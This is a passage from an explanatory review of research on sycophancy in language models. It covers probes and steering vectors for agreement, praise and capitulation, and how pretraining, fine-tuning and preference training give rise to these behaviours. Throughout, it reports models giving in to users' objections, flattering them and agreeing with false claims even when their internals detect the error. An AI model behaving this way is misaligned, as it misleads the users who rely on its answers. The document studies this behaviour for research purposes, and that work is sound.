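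A direction can serve as a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from activations. A reply's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in w. The capitulating replies score 12 and 18, and the others 3 and 9, so a cut-off of 10 separates them. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a random reply with the behaviour scores higher than a random reply without it. Here the AUROC is 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

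The same direction can also serve as a steering vector. Adding (3, 0) to the activations (2, 2) gives (5, 2), the average for capitulation. If the model then capitulates more often, the direction influences the behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the two lengths. In the invented model, the direction for capitulation is (3, 0). If the direction for praise were (0, 4), the cosine would be 0, and steering towards capitulation would not move the model towards praise. If it were (3, 4), the cosine would be 9 / (3 × 5) = 0.6, and steering towards one would move the model part of the way towards the other.

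The logic of the experiments comes from research on brain damage. If one patient can understand speech but not produce it, and another can produce it but not understand it, the two abilities probably depend on different processes. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) call this pattern, a double dissociation, the gold standard of evidence in cognitive science. One patient alone would be weaker evidence, because the lost ability might just be harder. The equivalent in a language model is to change agreement without changing praise, and vice versa.

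### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for the directions of sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise, mainly in the open model Qwen3-30B. They used sums and simple facts, such as which country a city is in.

In layers 2 to 10, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 35. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement in every layer. The pattern was similar in four other models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

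Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement, praise and genuine agreement separately. Averaged across layers, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 23 times as much as it changed the more affected of the other two. The ratio was 22 for steering towards praise and 17 for genuine agreement. They conclude that the three behaviours are separate features that developers can control independently.

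This steering test separates the two kinds of agreement less clearly than it appears to. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Genuine agreement therefore couldn't rise when the researchers increased sycophantic agreement, and sycophantic agreement could hardly fall when they reduced genuine agreement. A single vector that made the model more or less likely to agree with any claim would have given the same results. The comparison with praise doesn't have this problem, because praise could have risen when they steered towards sycophantic agreement, and it hardly did.

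Vennemeyer and colleagues ran a better test on 2,451 prompts based on questions that people often get wrong. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8 per cent of replies and with true claims in 5.8 per cent. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 percentage points or raised it by 2.9, depending on the sign, while genuine agreement moved by only 0.2 or 0.1 points. They report a ratio of about 26 between the two effects.

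But genuine agreement was much rarer to begin with. Relative to the starting rates, sycophantic agreement changed by 6 to 9 per cent and genuine agreement by 2 to 3 per cent, so the ratio was closer to three. The vector for genuine agreement was much more selective by the same measure, changing genuine agreement by 16 to 21 per cent and sycophantic agreement by 1 per cent or less. The two kinds of agreement therefore seem partly separable, although all these effects are small.

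### What the directions might represent

Vennemeyer and colleagues supplied the praise in these experiments by putting compliments in front of both right and wrong answers, then recorded the activations at the end of the response. The resulting direction may partly represent the presence of a compliment in the text, but it does more than that, since adding it made the model write compliments. However, because the researchers decided when praise appeared, these examples could not reveal a tendency that makes a model both agree and praise on its own. Westphal and Stern would likewise have found no connection between flattery and agreement if they had scripted when their managers complimented the chief executive and when they agreed with him.

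Genuine agreement endorses a true claim and sycophantic agreement endorses a false one, so a direction in the model's activations that separates them might only represent the difference between true and false claims.

Another invented model shows how this could happen. One of its two activations is 1 if the reply accepts the user's claim, and the other is 1 if the reply is true.

| Reply | Accepts the claim | Is true |
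|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false claim | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts a true claim | 1 | 1 |
| Rejects a claim and gives the right answer | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects a claim and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

The direction for sycophantic agreement is the first row minus the average of the other three, which is (1, 0) − (1/3, 2/3) = (2/3, −2/3). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (1, 1) − (1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 2/3). The cosine between the two directions is 0. In an early layer, where the model hasn't yet computed whether the reply is true, the second number is 0 in every row. Both directions are then (2/3, 0), and their cosine is 1.

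So a cosine that starts near 1 and falls to about 0 could come from a model that represents agreement and truth but nothing specific to sycophancy. This model could also pass the steering test. Adding (2/3, −2/3) pushes it towards agreement and falsehood. Both pushes favour accepting a user's false claim, but they cancel out when the claim is true.

Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty is an open question.

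### Is it only true against false?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes that detect false statements also detect sycophantic answers in Llama 3.3 70B. They used true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and trained a separate probe on each kind. Each probe worked well on the other kinds, but the probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting when the model had changed its answer to a science question to match the user's. This suggests that the model does not represent sycophantic answers simply as false statements.

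Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by steering in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. Steering a small Gemma model from Google along a truthfulness direction improved its accuracy, but the model still gave up correct answers about as often as before when a user objected. The truthfulness direction had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 with the direction for capitulation.

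Both results suggest that sycophantic agreement involves more than falsehood. However, Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the kinds of statement together, including the sycophantic answers, and it performed well on each. The model therefore had a direction common to all these kinds of falsehood, which the narrower probes had missed. So two behaviours may share a direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other.

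They also found that the ordinary cosine is a poor measure of what two probes share. Llama's activations contain 8,192 numbers, but in these experiments they varied along fewer than 100 directions, so most of what goes into a cosine is close to noise. The ordinary cosine accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how well a probe worked on new kinds of statement. Giving more weight to the directions in which activations vary most raised this to 98 per cent. A cosine of 0.07 between two kinds of agreement is therefore weaker evidence of separation than it appears.

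In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared attention heads as well as directions. Pandey ranked the heads in each of twelve open models by how much their output differed between true and false statements, then ranked them again using prompts in which a user expressed a right or wrong opinion about a trivia question. Between 40 and 87 per cent of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Some overlap was likely, because both rankings compared something true with something false.

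A more informative test is to switch off the shared heads. In a small Gemma model, this raised agreement with users' false claims from 28 to 81 per cent but hardly changed accuracy at judging statements (69 to 70 per cent). Pandey concludes that models detect the error and agree anyway. The heads seem to reduce agreement, since it rose without them, although Pandey describes them as both detecting falsehood and driving agreement.

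When users instead stated opinions on contested questions with no right answer, many of the same heads were active, but what they added to the residual stream pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to the one for facts (the cosine was below 0.14). Switching these heads off had small and inconsistent effects. Whether agreement about facts and agreement about opinions share a mechanism therefore depends partly on whether using some of the same heads is enough to count as sharing one.

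### Facts and opinions in two models

Baez and colleagues studied the same distinction using replies that the models had written themselves. In the facts set, a user made a false claim and the assistant corrected it. In the opinions set, a user stated a strong opinion and the assistant took a neutral position. The researchers generated these opening turns, added an objection from the user, and then let Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B write the next reply. For each model and set, they collected 500 replies that gave in to the objection and 500 that didn't.

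The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on one set and tested on the same set or the other one.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a probe for one kind of capitulation, over facts or over opinions, worked almost as well on the other. In Llama, it lost most of its accuracy on the other kind but still did better than guessing. The steering vectors for the two kinds were also similar in Gemma (cosine 0.84) but not in Llama (−0.11). In Gemma, each vector changed both behaviours. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of capitulation over opinions by 59 percentage points, while the fact vector changed it by only 19.

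Even the narrow question of whether giving in over facts resembles giving in over opinions has different answers for different models. Steering this Gemma model away from giving in over facts would probably make it firmer about opinions too, but the same method would do much less in this Llama model.

The two sets of conversations may also have differed in ways unrelated to sycophancy. The researchers recorded activations at the end of each reply, so if Llama tends to apologise when it concedes a fact and sound enthusiastic when it adopts an opinion, the probes could have detected that difference in wording. Baez and colleagues matched the conversations for length and kept the users' objections similar, but they acknowledge that some unrelated differences probably remain.

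### Less sycophancy, and less agreement that the Earth is round

In the steering test by Vennemeyer and colleagues, one kind of agreement started at its maximum and the other near zero. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, avoided this by comparing two kinds that were both common at the start. Buchan asked Llama 3 8B to talk like a friend and say whether it agreed with the user. On 7 of 25 topics, it usually agreed with both of two opposite opinions, for instance that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On average, it agreed 93 per cent of the time on these topics and 96 per cent of the time with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round.

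Buchan then steered the model away from agreement, using a vector made from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing. Agreement with the contradictory opinions fell by 89 per cent, while agreement with the facts fell by only 14 per cent, or by 20 per cent in another of Buchan's calculations. The vector was therefore not specific to sycophancy, because it also made the model less willing to say that the Earth is round.

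The two kinds of agreement produced different activation patterns, but the steering vector overlapped both about equally. Buchan describes the distinction as readable but not writable, meaning researchers could detect it but could not use this vector to change only one kind of agreement.

The topics may explain much of the inequality. Five of the seven were matters of taste, such as whether tea is better than coffee. The model has probably learned little that would counter a push towards disagreement on these, but it has learned a great deal that supports a round Earth. The same push could therefore have very different effects even if a single process produced both kinds of agreement. Buchan similarly suggests that stored knowledge may make agreement about facts more robust.

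The contradictory agreement also depended on the instruction to talk like a friend. It fell from 93 to 5 per cent with neutral wording, so the model may have been following that instruction more than showing a habit. Buchan's results come from a compressed version of one 8-billion-parameter model.

### Three personas and a common direction

Jain and colleagues divided sycophancy by its supposed motive. They drew on personality research to write instructions for three personas, one that would agree out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. They gave these and a neutral instruction to Gemma 2 9B in 948 situations involving social pressure. From layer 14 onwards, probes could identify the persona perfectly. A model that saw only the replies, and had five options to choose from, identified the condition 57.8 per cent of the time.

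Perfect identification is unsurprising, because the model had just read instructions specific to each persona. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations designed to bring out each mode, and the probe was still right 96.7 per cent of the time. But the situations differed in their wording and in the kind of pressure they applied, so the probe may have been recognising the situation rather than the mode, as the researchers acknowledge.

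The three modes shared a dominant direction and differed only in weaker components, and this overlap is more relevant to whether sycophancy is one thing. Adding eight of the directions for the approval-seeking persona to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of that persona's effect. But removing a persona's directions from a run that used that persona changed the output by less than 7 per cent, so the model evidently had other ways of producing the same behaviour.

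The paper's abstract claims that the modes "rely on distinct attention circuitry", but its detailed findings describe "a largely shared set of attention heads", and the measurements support the second description. Of 96 heads, 26 mattered more for the warm persona than for the others, but no head was specific to either of the other two. Disabling the heads most important to the warm persona all at once removed less than 5 per cent of the layer's effect.

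So one model can have three modes that are easy to tell apart but share a direction and most of their heads. The same experiment could therefore be used to argue both that the behaviours are distinct and that they are one phenomenon.

### Before and after the model gives in

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tried to find the point at which a user's opinion changes a model's answer. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions in which the user claimed to believe a wrong answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they worked out which answer the model would choose if it stopped at each layer. For roughly the first half of the layers, it had no clear preference. Around layer 19 it began to favour the user's answer, and several layers later its activations as a whole diverged sharply from those it had without the opinion.

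The paper describes these as two stages, a change of preference followed by a deeper change in representation. But it places the peak of the second stage at layer 23 in one passage and layer 32 in another.

An activation-copying experiment was meant to show that the later change caused the agreement. Copying activations at layer 32 from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it reduced agreement by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap induced agreement. But Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, so copying the last layer's activations is nearly the same as copying the answer, and the swap doesn't show where in the network the model switched to agreeing.

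Another of their results does suggest that it matters whether the belief is the user's. The models agreed more often when a wrong belief began with "I believe" than when it began with "they believe", by 13.6 per cent on average. If the models represented only agreement and truth, they should agree equally often in both cases.

A capitulation direction would be most convincing if researchers could find it before the model started to reply. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for one in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with about 1 billion. The models answered trivia questions, a user objected, and the researchers recorded the activations just before the second answer.

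At first they seemed to have found it, with an AUROC of 0.81 in a pilot using 52 of Qwen's replies. But each token in that model has 1,536 activations at every layer, and with so few replies, it is possible to find a direction that separates almost any two groups, even random ones. When they tested directions on questions they hadn't used to calculate them, the best AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. The method itself worked, since the same procedure perfectly distinguished cases where the user had objected from cases where they hadn't.

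This is a warning about probes that read activations after a reply, as in the experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues and by Baez and colleagues. By then the model may already have written "you're right", so the probe may be detecting the result of giving in. The failure in two very small models doesn't show that larger ones lack such a direction, or that it isn't somewhere else. Genadi and colleagues could read capitulation from the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B with 99.6 per cent accuracy, but steering the residual stream had almost no effect on capitulation. Steering selected attention heads reduced capitulation from 40.7 to 34.4 per cent in Gemma, and from 51.7 to 25 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama, steering the heads in a random direction also reduced it, to 42.7 per cent, so part of the improvement may have come simply from disturbing the model.

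Aamir and Bin Adil also ran a test close to the one suggested earlier for Ruth's bill. One of their scripted users claimed to be an expert, and another said the answer was upsetting. The small Llama model switched from correct answers to wrong ones 52 per cent of the time when the user was upset and 37 per cent when the user claimed expertise. Qwen switched 38 per cent of the time in both cases, and its highest rate, 50 per cent, came when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Llama's behaviour looks more like yielding to displeasure than treating the user as a source of evidence, while Qwen's doesn't clearly fit either description. Even capitulation by itself may therefore work differently in different models.

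### One vector for everything

Many researchers still treat sycophancy as a single trait, and their methods often work. Anthropic's persona vectors research, for example, automated the difference-in-means method so that developers could monitor and adjust traits including sycophancy, according to Vennemeyer and colleagues. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gave each reply a single score from 0 to 100 that covered agreeing with doubtful claims, flattering mediocre work, validating bad plans, copying opinions and giving in to pressure. It used that score to judge the effect of a single steering direction.

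A single vector can change several behaviours even if they are distinct. In the first invented model, the direction for capitulation was (3, 0), and one possible direction for praise was (0, 4). A direction computed from an equal mix of examples of both might be (1.5, 2), and adding it would increase both behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain the success of earlier steering experiments in much the same way.

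The choice of examples also affects what a vector does. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three vectors for capitulation. The most effective one came from replies with an added sentence of agreement or disagreement, such as an apology for the mistake. That vector may combine apologising with changing an answer, though a model can apologise without changing its answer.

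Anthropic's work on emotion vectors comes closer to suggesting a common influence. Its researchers found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to emotions such as happiness, love and calm. Strengthening these positive directions made the model more sycophantic, and weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher. A representation of warmth might therefore affect both how readily a model agrees and how generously it praises. Steering can show that such a representation is able to change these behaviours, but not that it is what normally produces them. (Training a model to be warmer is a different intervention, which changes its parameters.)

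### Two taps on one pipe

The experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues make it unlikely that one direction in the later layers produces both agreement and praise. They don't rule out an earlier representation of what the user would like to hear that feeds into both. Two behaviours can pass the test of double dissociation and still share a source, just as a kitchen tap and a bathroom tap can each run without the other, but closing the valve in the street stops both.

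Finding separate directions for two behaviours can also be weak evidence that they are different kinds of sycophancy. A model that can write compliments in English and French must represent the difference between the languages somewhere. A probe could presumably tell the English compliments from the French ones, and steering might change one without the other, but that would not make them different kinds of sycophancy. Some differences between agreement and praise are similar, since "yes, it's £272" and "you're a born poet" use different words and serve different purposes in a conversation.

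Finding a common mechanism would require an intervention that changed both behaviours, and evidence that it wasn't simply making the model worse, warmer or more inclined to say yes. A good experiment would start from replies in which a model had capitulated, overpraised or taken the user's side of its own accord, and record the activations before each reply began. For comparison, it would include users who were right, poems that were good and friends who had been treated fairly. Researchers could then steer along the direction for one behaviour and check whether the others changed. None of the experiments described here has done this, and none has compared a reply like the one about Dana with both capitulation and praise.

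The choice of models also limits these findings. Outside researchers need access to a model's activations, so they mostly work with open models, and much of the steering described here was done on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Results can change with size, as Pandey found when switching off the shared heads. This had a large effect in a small Gemma model but was no longer a reliable test at 70 billion parameters, where other parts of a model can take over.

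The mechanism behind sycophancy may remain even when a model becomes less sycophantic. Meta built Llama 3.3 70B from the same base model as Llama 3.1 70B and changed only the post-training. Agreement with users' false claims fell from 39 to 3.5 per cent. Pandey found that, after the update, the attention heads involved in judging false statements still largely overlapped with those involved in responding to users' false claims.

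## Do the behaviours have a common cause in training?

Meta's new post-training removed most of Llama's agreement with users' false claims, but that doesn't mean the old post-training had caused it, because post-training can correct a problem it didn't create. To find the cause, researchers have to look at which responses are rewarded in training and compare models before and after each stage.

The usual explanation is that raters like being told that they are right and that their work is good, so they choose responses that do this, and RLHF makes the assistant produce more of them. If this is correct, the wrong total for Ruth's weekend, the praise for her poem and the reassurance about Dana all have the same cause.

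### What raters and preference models favour

Sharma and colleagues provided the main experimental support for this explanation. They tested five assistants from 2023 (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2), all trained with human feedback, and found sycophancy in every one. When a user doubted its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

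The five assistants also had pretraining and fine-tuning in common, so Sharma and colleagues went on to examine the preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, with a human choice for each pair. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

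P(people prefer A to B) = logistic(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)

Each f is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each w is the weight that raters seem to give that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters did.

Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of a rater's choice. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen, and no feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Even so, with the settings of the earlier worked example, a 56 per cent preference for agreement would raise an assistant's agreement with errors from 10 to about 55 per cent.

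For each of 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues also generated a persuasive response that supported it and others that corrected it. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers preferred the falsehood to the explained correction in more than 35 per cent of the hardest cases. They were judging replies to somebody else and couldn't look anything up, so they probably chose the falsehoods because they found them convincing rather than flattering.

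The preference model's effect on the finished assistant was less consistent, and could reverse depending on the procedure used. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback on a text came to depend more on whether the user liked it, and the assistant repeated users' wrong attributions of poems more often. Its tendency to adopt users' suggested answers hardly changed. The researchers also sampled up to 32 responses from an earlier model and kept the one that the same preference model scored highest. This made the assistant less likely to repeat wrong attributions or adopt suggested answers.

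Other researchers have found a similar bias towards social sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* cites Cheng and colleagues' *ELEPHANT* as one of several papers reporting that human preference data, or preference models trained on it, favour sycophantic responses.

### The thumbs-up button

The GPT-4o update seems to fit the usual explanation well. OpenAI says the update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People who press those buttons are judging replies to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce more sycophantic models.

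OpenAI also blamed other changes in the update, including changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. On this account, reinforcement learning both encouraged and restrained sycophancy, and the update changed the balance between the two. OpenAI gives no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

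OpenAI's tests before release had a similar weakness. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it trusted the users over the testers.

### Starting a behaviour and strengthening it

Even if RLHF strengthens sycophancy, something else may have started it. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation can amplify a bias but not create one. In their formula, a response with zero probability before optimisation stays at zero however high its score, and a very rare response usually stays fairly rare.

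A model must therefore already agree or flatter fairly often before a round of RLHF can make it do so most of the time. It could have learned to do this from its pretraining text or from the sample answers used in fine-tuning.

Perez and colleagues found evidence for pretraining as a cause in 2022. When the prompt included a user's biography, larger models echoed the user's views more. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and even models with none echoed the user. Perez and colleagues suggested that internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views. A model trained to predict that text might therefore answer a conservative with a conservative opinion.

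Other early results were mixed, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2023 a writer known as nostalgebraist repeated one set of the questions on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models, which were fine-tuned on requests and answers, clearly agreed with the user. That year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more. The sycophancy grew with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further.

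Companies have long since replaced those models, but results from later ones suggest that both sides were partly right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* put the same kind of opinion questions to the base versions of three newer open models. The base models sided with the user 71 or 72 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The released assistants built from them did so 92 to 94 per cent of the time.

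### Base models are not what they were

Base models are still trained only to predict text, but that text now often includes output from earlier AI assistants. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what a model learns from ordinary human writing.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared five base models with the assistants made from them. Their prompts contained misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer or an invented earlier reply from the assistant. Four of the base models switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5 per cent as often as their assistants did. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times, and its assistant about 5,950 times. (These are counts, so a base model that got fewer questions right at first also had fewer chances to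 switch.)

The exception was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, whose base model switched 5,580 times, more often than its assistant. Alibaba had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues think this may explain the result, though their comparison can't test that explanation.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints (versions saved during training) from 30 model lineages to see when models began to give in. In each test, a user described an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers supplied the assistant's verdict, and the user then stated the opposite opinion. Because models sometimes drop a verdict without any pressure, Huang and Cai subtracted the rate at which the models did so after a neutral remark.

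OLMo 3 7B's developers publish its data and training stages. At first, the user's opposition made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. After the developers began including instruction data in the training text, the effect rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps. In Apertus 8B, the effect was 10 points in the base model and 27 after fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B already changed its verdict under opposition at the earliest checkpoint tested.

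In most model lineages, the behaviour was present before post-training. Post-training changed it by a median of 11 points, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. So even a single kind of sycophancy can begin at different stages of training in different models, depending on the data their developers used.

### What fine-tuning adds

*Don't Blame The Preferences* examined three open models at each stage of training, using three existing tests. The first measures how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one after an objection, as in *SycEval*. The second uses the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, and the third averages four measures of social sycophancy from *ELEPHANT*. All scores are percentages.

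| Behaviour | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulation | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Capitulation | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Capitulation | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreement with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agreement with opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
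| Agreement with opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training, which is usually blamed for sycophancy, raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the social sycophancy had appeared by the end of fine-tuning, the stage in which the models learned to imitate sample answers. Validation and indirectness rose especially sharply, but the base models already tended to accept the user's framing.

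The scores are also evidence against a single cause. In all three models, capitulation fell between the base model and the end of fine-tuning, while social sycophancy and agreement with opinions rose. But comparing only the base and fine-tuned scores can miss changes in between. SmolLM3's capitulation had dropped to 24.5 per cent by the end of an intermediate stage, and fine-tuning then raised it to 53.4 per cent.

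The researchers also tried to measure how sycophantic the training data were. They computed a sycophancy direction from opinion questions and measured how strongly each training example activated it. Preference data and fine-tuning data had similar average scores, but the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In each model, the four highest-scoring datasets were all fine-tuning datasets.

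This part of the evidence is weaker because the direction may partly measure cheerful writing: high-scoring examples tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". The number of examples also doesn't reliably indicate their influence, because preference training uses the difference between two responses. However, in all three models, the preferred responses scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so the preference data pushed the models towards whatever the direction measures.

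Blaming fine-tuning is also difficult because other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already been through preference training. If an assistant learns to gush from an older assistant's replies, the older assistant may have learned it from human raters. The researchers acknowledge this and report one preliminary check, in which a set of human preference data scored lower than both the fine-tuning data and the preference data, but this can't establish where the older models learned to gush.

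### Uncertain, or just compliant?

A model may also give in because it wasn't sure of its answer. Yao and colleagues separate how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. For a wrong option suggested by the user, they calculate:

lead = ln(probability of the model's answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

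The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the suggested answer 30 per cent. Its lead is ln(60/30), or about 0.7, so a push of 1 changes its answer. After post-training, the probabilities might be 98 and 1 per cent, a lead of about 4.6. A push of 3 would not change that answer, although the user's claim now has three times the influence. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the model less sycophantic.

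Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Post-training made the typical lead between two and twenty times as large. But every base model already responded to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each pair of base and released models on each dataset, and the direction was the same for both models in 196 of 200 cases.

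Just mentioning that B was one of the listed options moved the models' answers at least half as far as a professor's statement that the answer was B, so part of the effect had little to do with trust. A text predictor is more likely to produce a letter that has just appeared in its prompt.

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released assistants abandoned more than half of the answers they had been least certain of, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they had been most certain of. When the user also named a wrong alternative, Llama 3.1's assistant abandoned nearly all of even its most certain answers. Uncertainty can't explain that behaviour, which they call compliance and trace to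 post-training.

Ruth's objection to the £282 was of the first kind because she didn't offer another figure. If her assistant is like these models, its base model would probably have kept the right total.

This seems to contradict the table, in which base models capitulated more than the finished assistants. The difference may come partly from the objections, which in *SycEval* often argue for a particular wrong answer. Base models are also erratic. Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3, at the end of its first stage of pretraining, dropped 46 per cent of its verdicts after a neutral remark. A test with no neutral remark for comparison would count those changes as capitulation.

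Many of the base models Huang and Cai tested gave in to a user's opposition, which also differs from Yao and colleagues' results. But Huang and Cai had supplied the verdicts themselves, so a model might have been giving up an answer it would never have chosen. Yao and colleagues considered only correct answers that the model itself had given.

### Preference training without a preference for agreement

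Capitulation can rise during preference training even when nobody has rewarded it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) show this with OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They objected in 11 different ways to the model's correct answers to 1,000 questions. The model gave in 12 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 32 per cent of the time after preference training.

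OLMo 3's developers had used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate preference model. In almost half of the pairs, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected response. Nobody had compared the responses in these pairs, and the developers relied on the larger model's answers being better.

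Blank and colleagues found almost no sycophancy in the preference data. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the kind of capitulation they were studying. An automatic judge found agreement with the user's position in 5.9 per cent of preferred responses and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. When just one response in a pair accepted a false premise, it was preferred only 10.6 per cent of the time. The model could not have learned from these data that agreement is good in general.

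The capitulation seems to have come from the difference between the two Qwen models. The large one, which wrote the preferred responses, capitulated 22.5 times as often as the small one, which wrote the rejected ones. DPO moves the student towards whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. That apparently included a readiness to give in, even in pairs where nobody had objected to anything. Training on these pairs alone produced a capitulation rate of 35 per cent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

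They then trained 15 versions of the student with different pairs of teachers. The main predictor was:

ln(capitulation rate of the preferred teacher / capitulation rate of the rejected teacher)

This accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' capitulation. Removing the 60,000 training examples that looked most responsible had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

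So a rise in sycophancy during preference training is not by itself evidence that people like being agreed with. A developer also cannot rule out a problem by reading the data, since each pair looked harmless.

The choice of teachers may also explain why preference training affects models differently. Tülu 3's developers drew their responses from a larger pool of models. Its capitulation fell during preference training in the table and in the tests by Blank and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, Tülu 3's capitulation rose to more than twice that of the fine-tuned version.

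The size of the effect still depends on the test. For the same stage of OLMo 3's training, Blank and colleagues found a rise of 20 points, while the table shows a rise of 3.3.

### Learning to agree by learning to be warm

Training a model to change its tone can also change other behaviour. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models on answers rewritten to sound warmer. They asked for the rewritten answers to use empathy, reassurance and the informal style of a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail the same. According to Ye and colleagues, this kind of training makes models substantially more sycophantic.

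If the rewriting followed the instructions, the rewritten answers were no less accurate than the originals, so the models became less reliable by learning to sound warm. Warmth is therefore a good candidate for a common cause. It could plausibly affect the poem, the reply about Dana and perhaps the bill.

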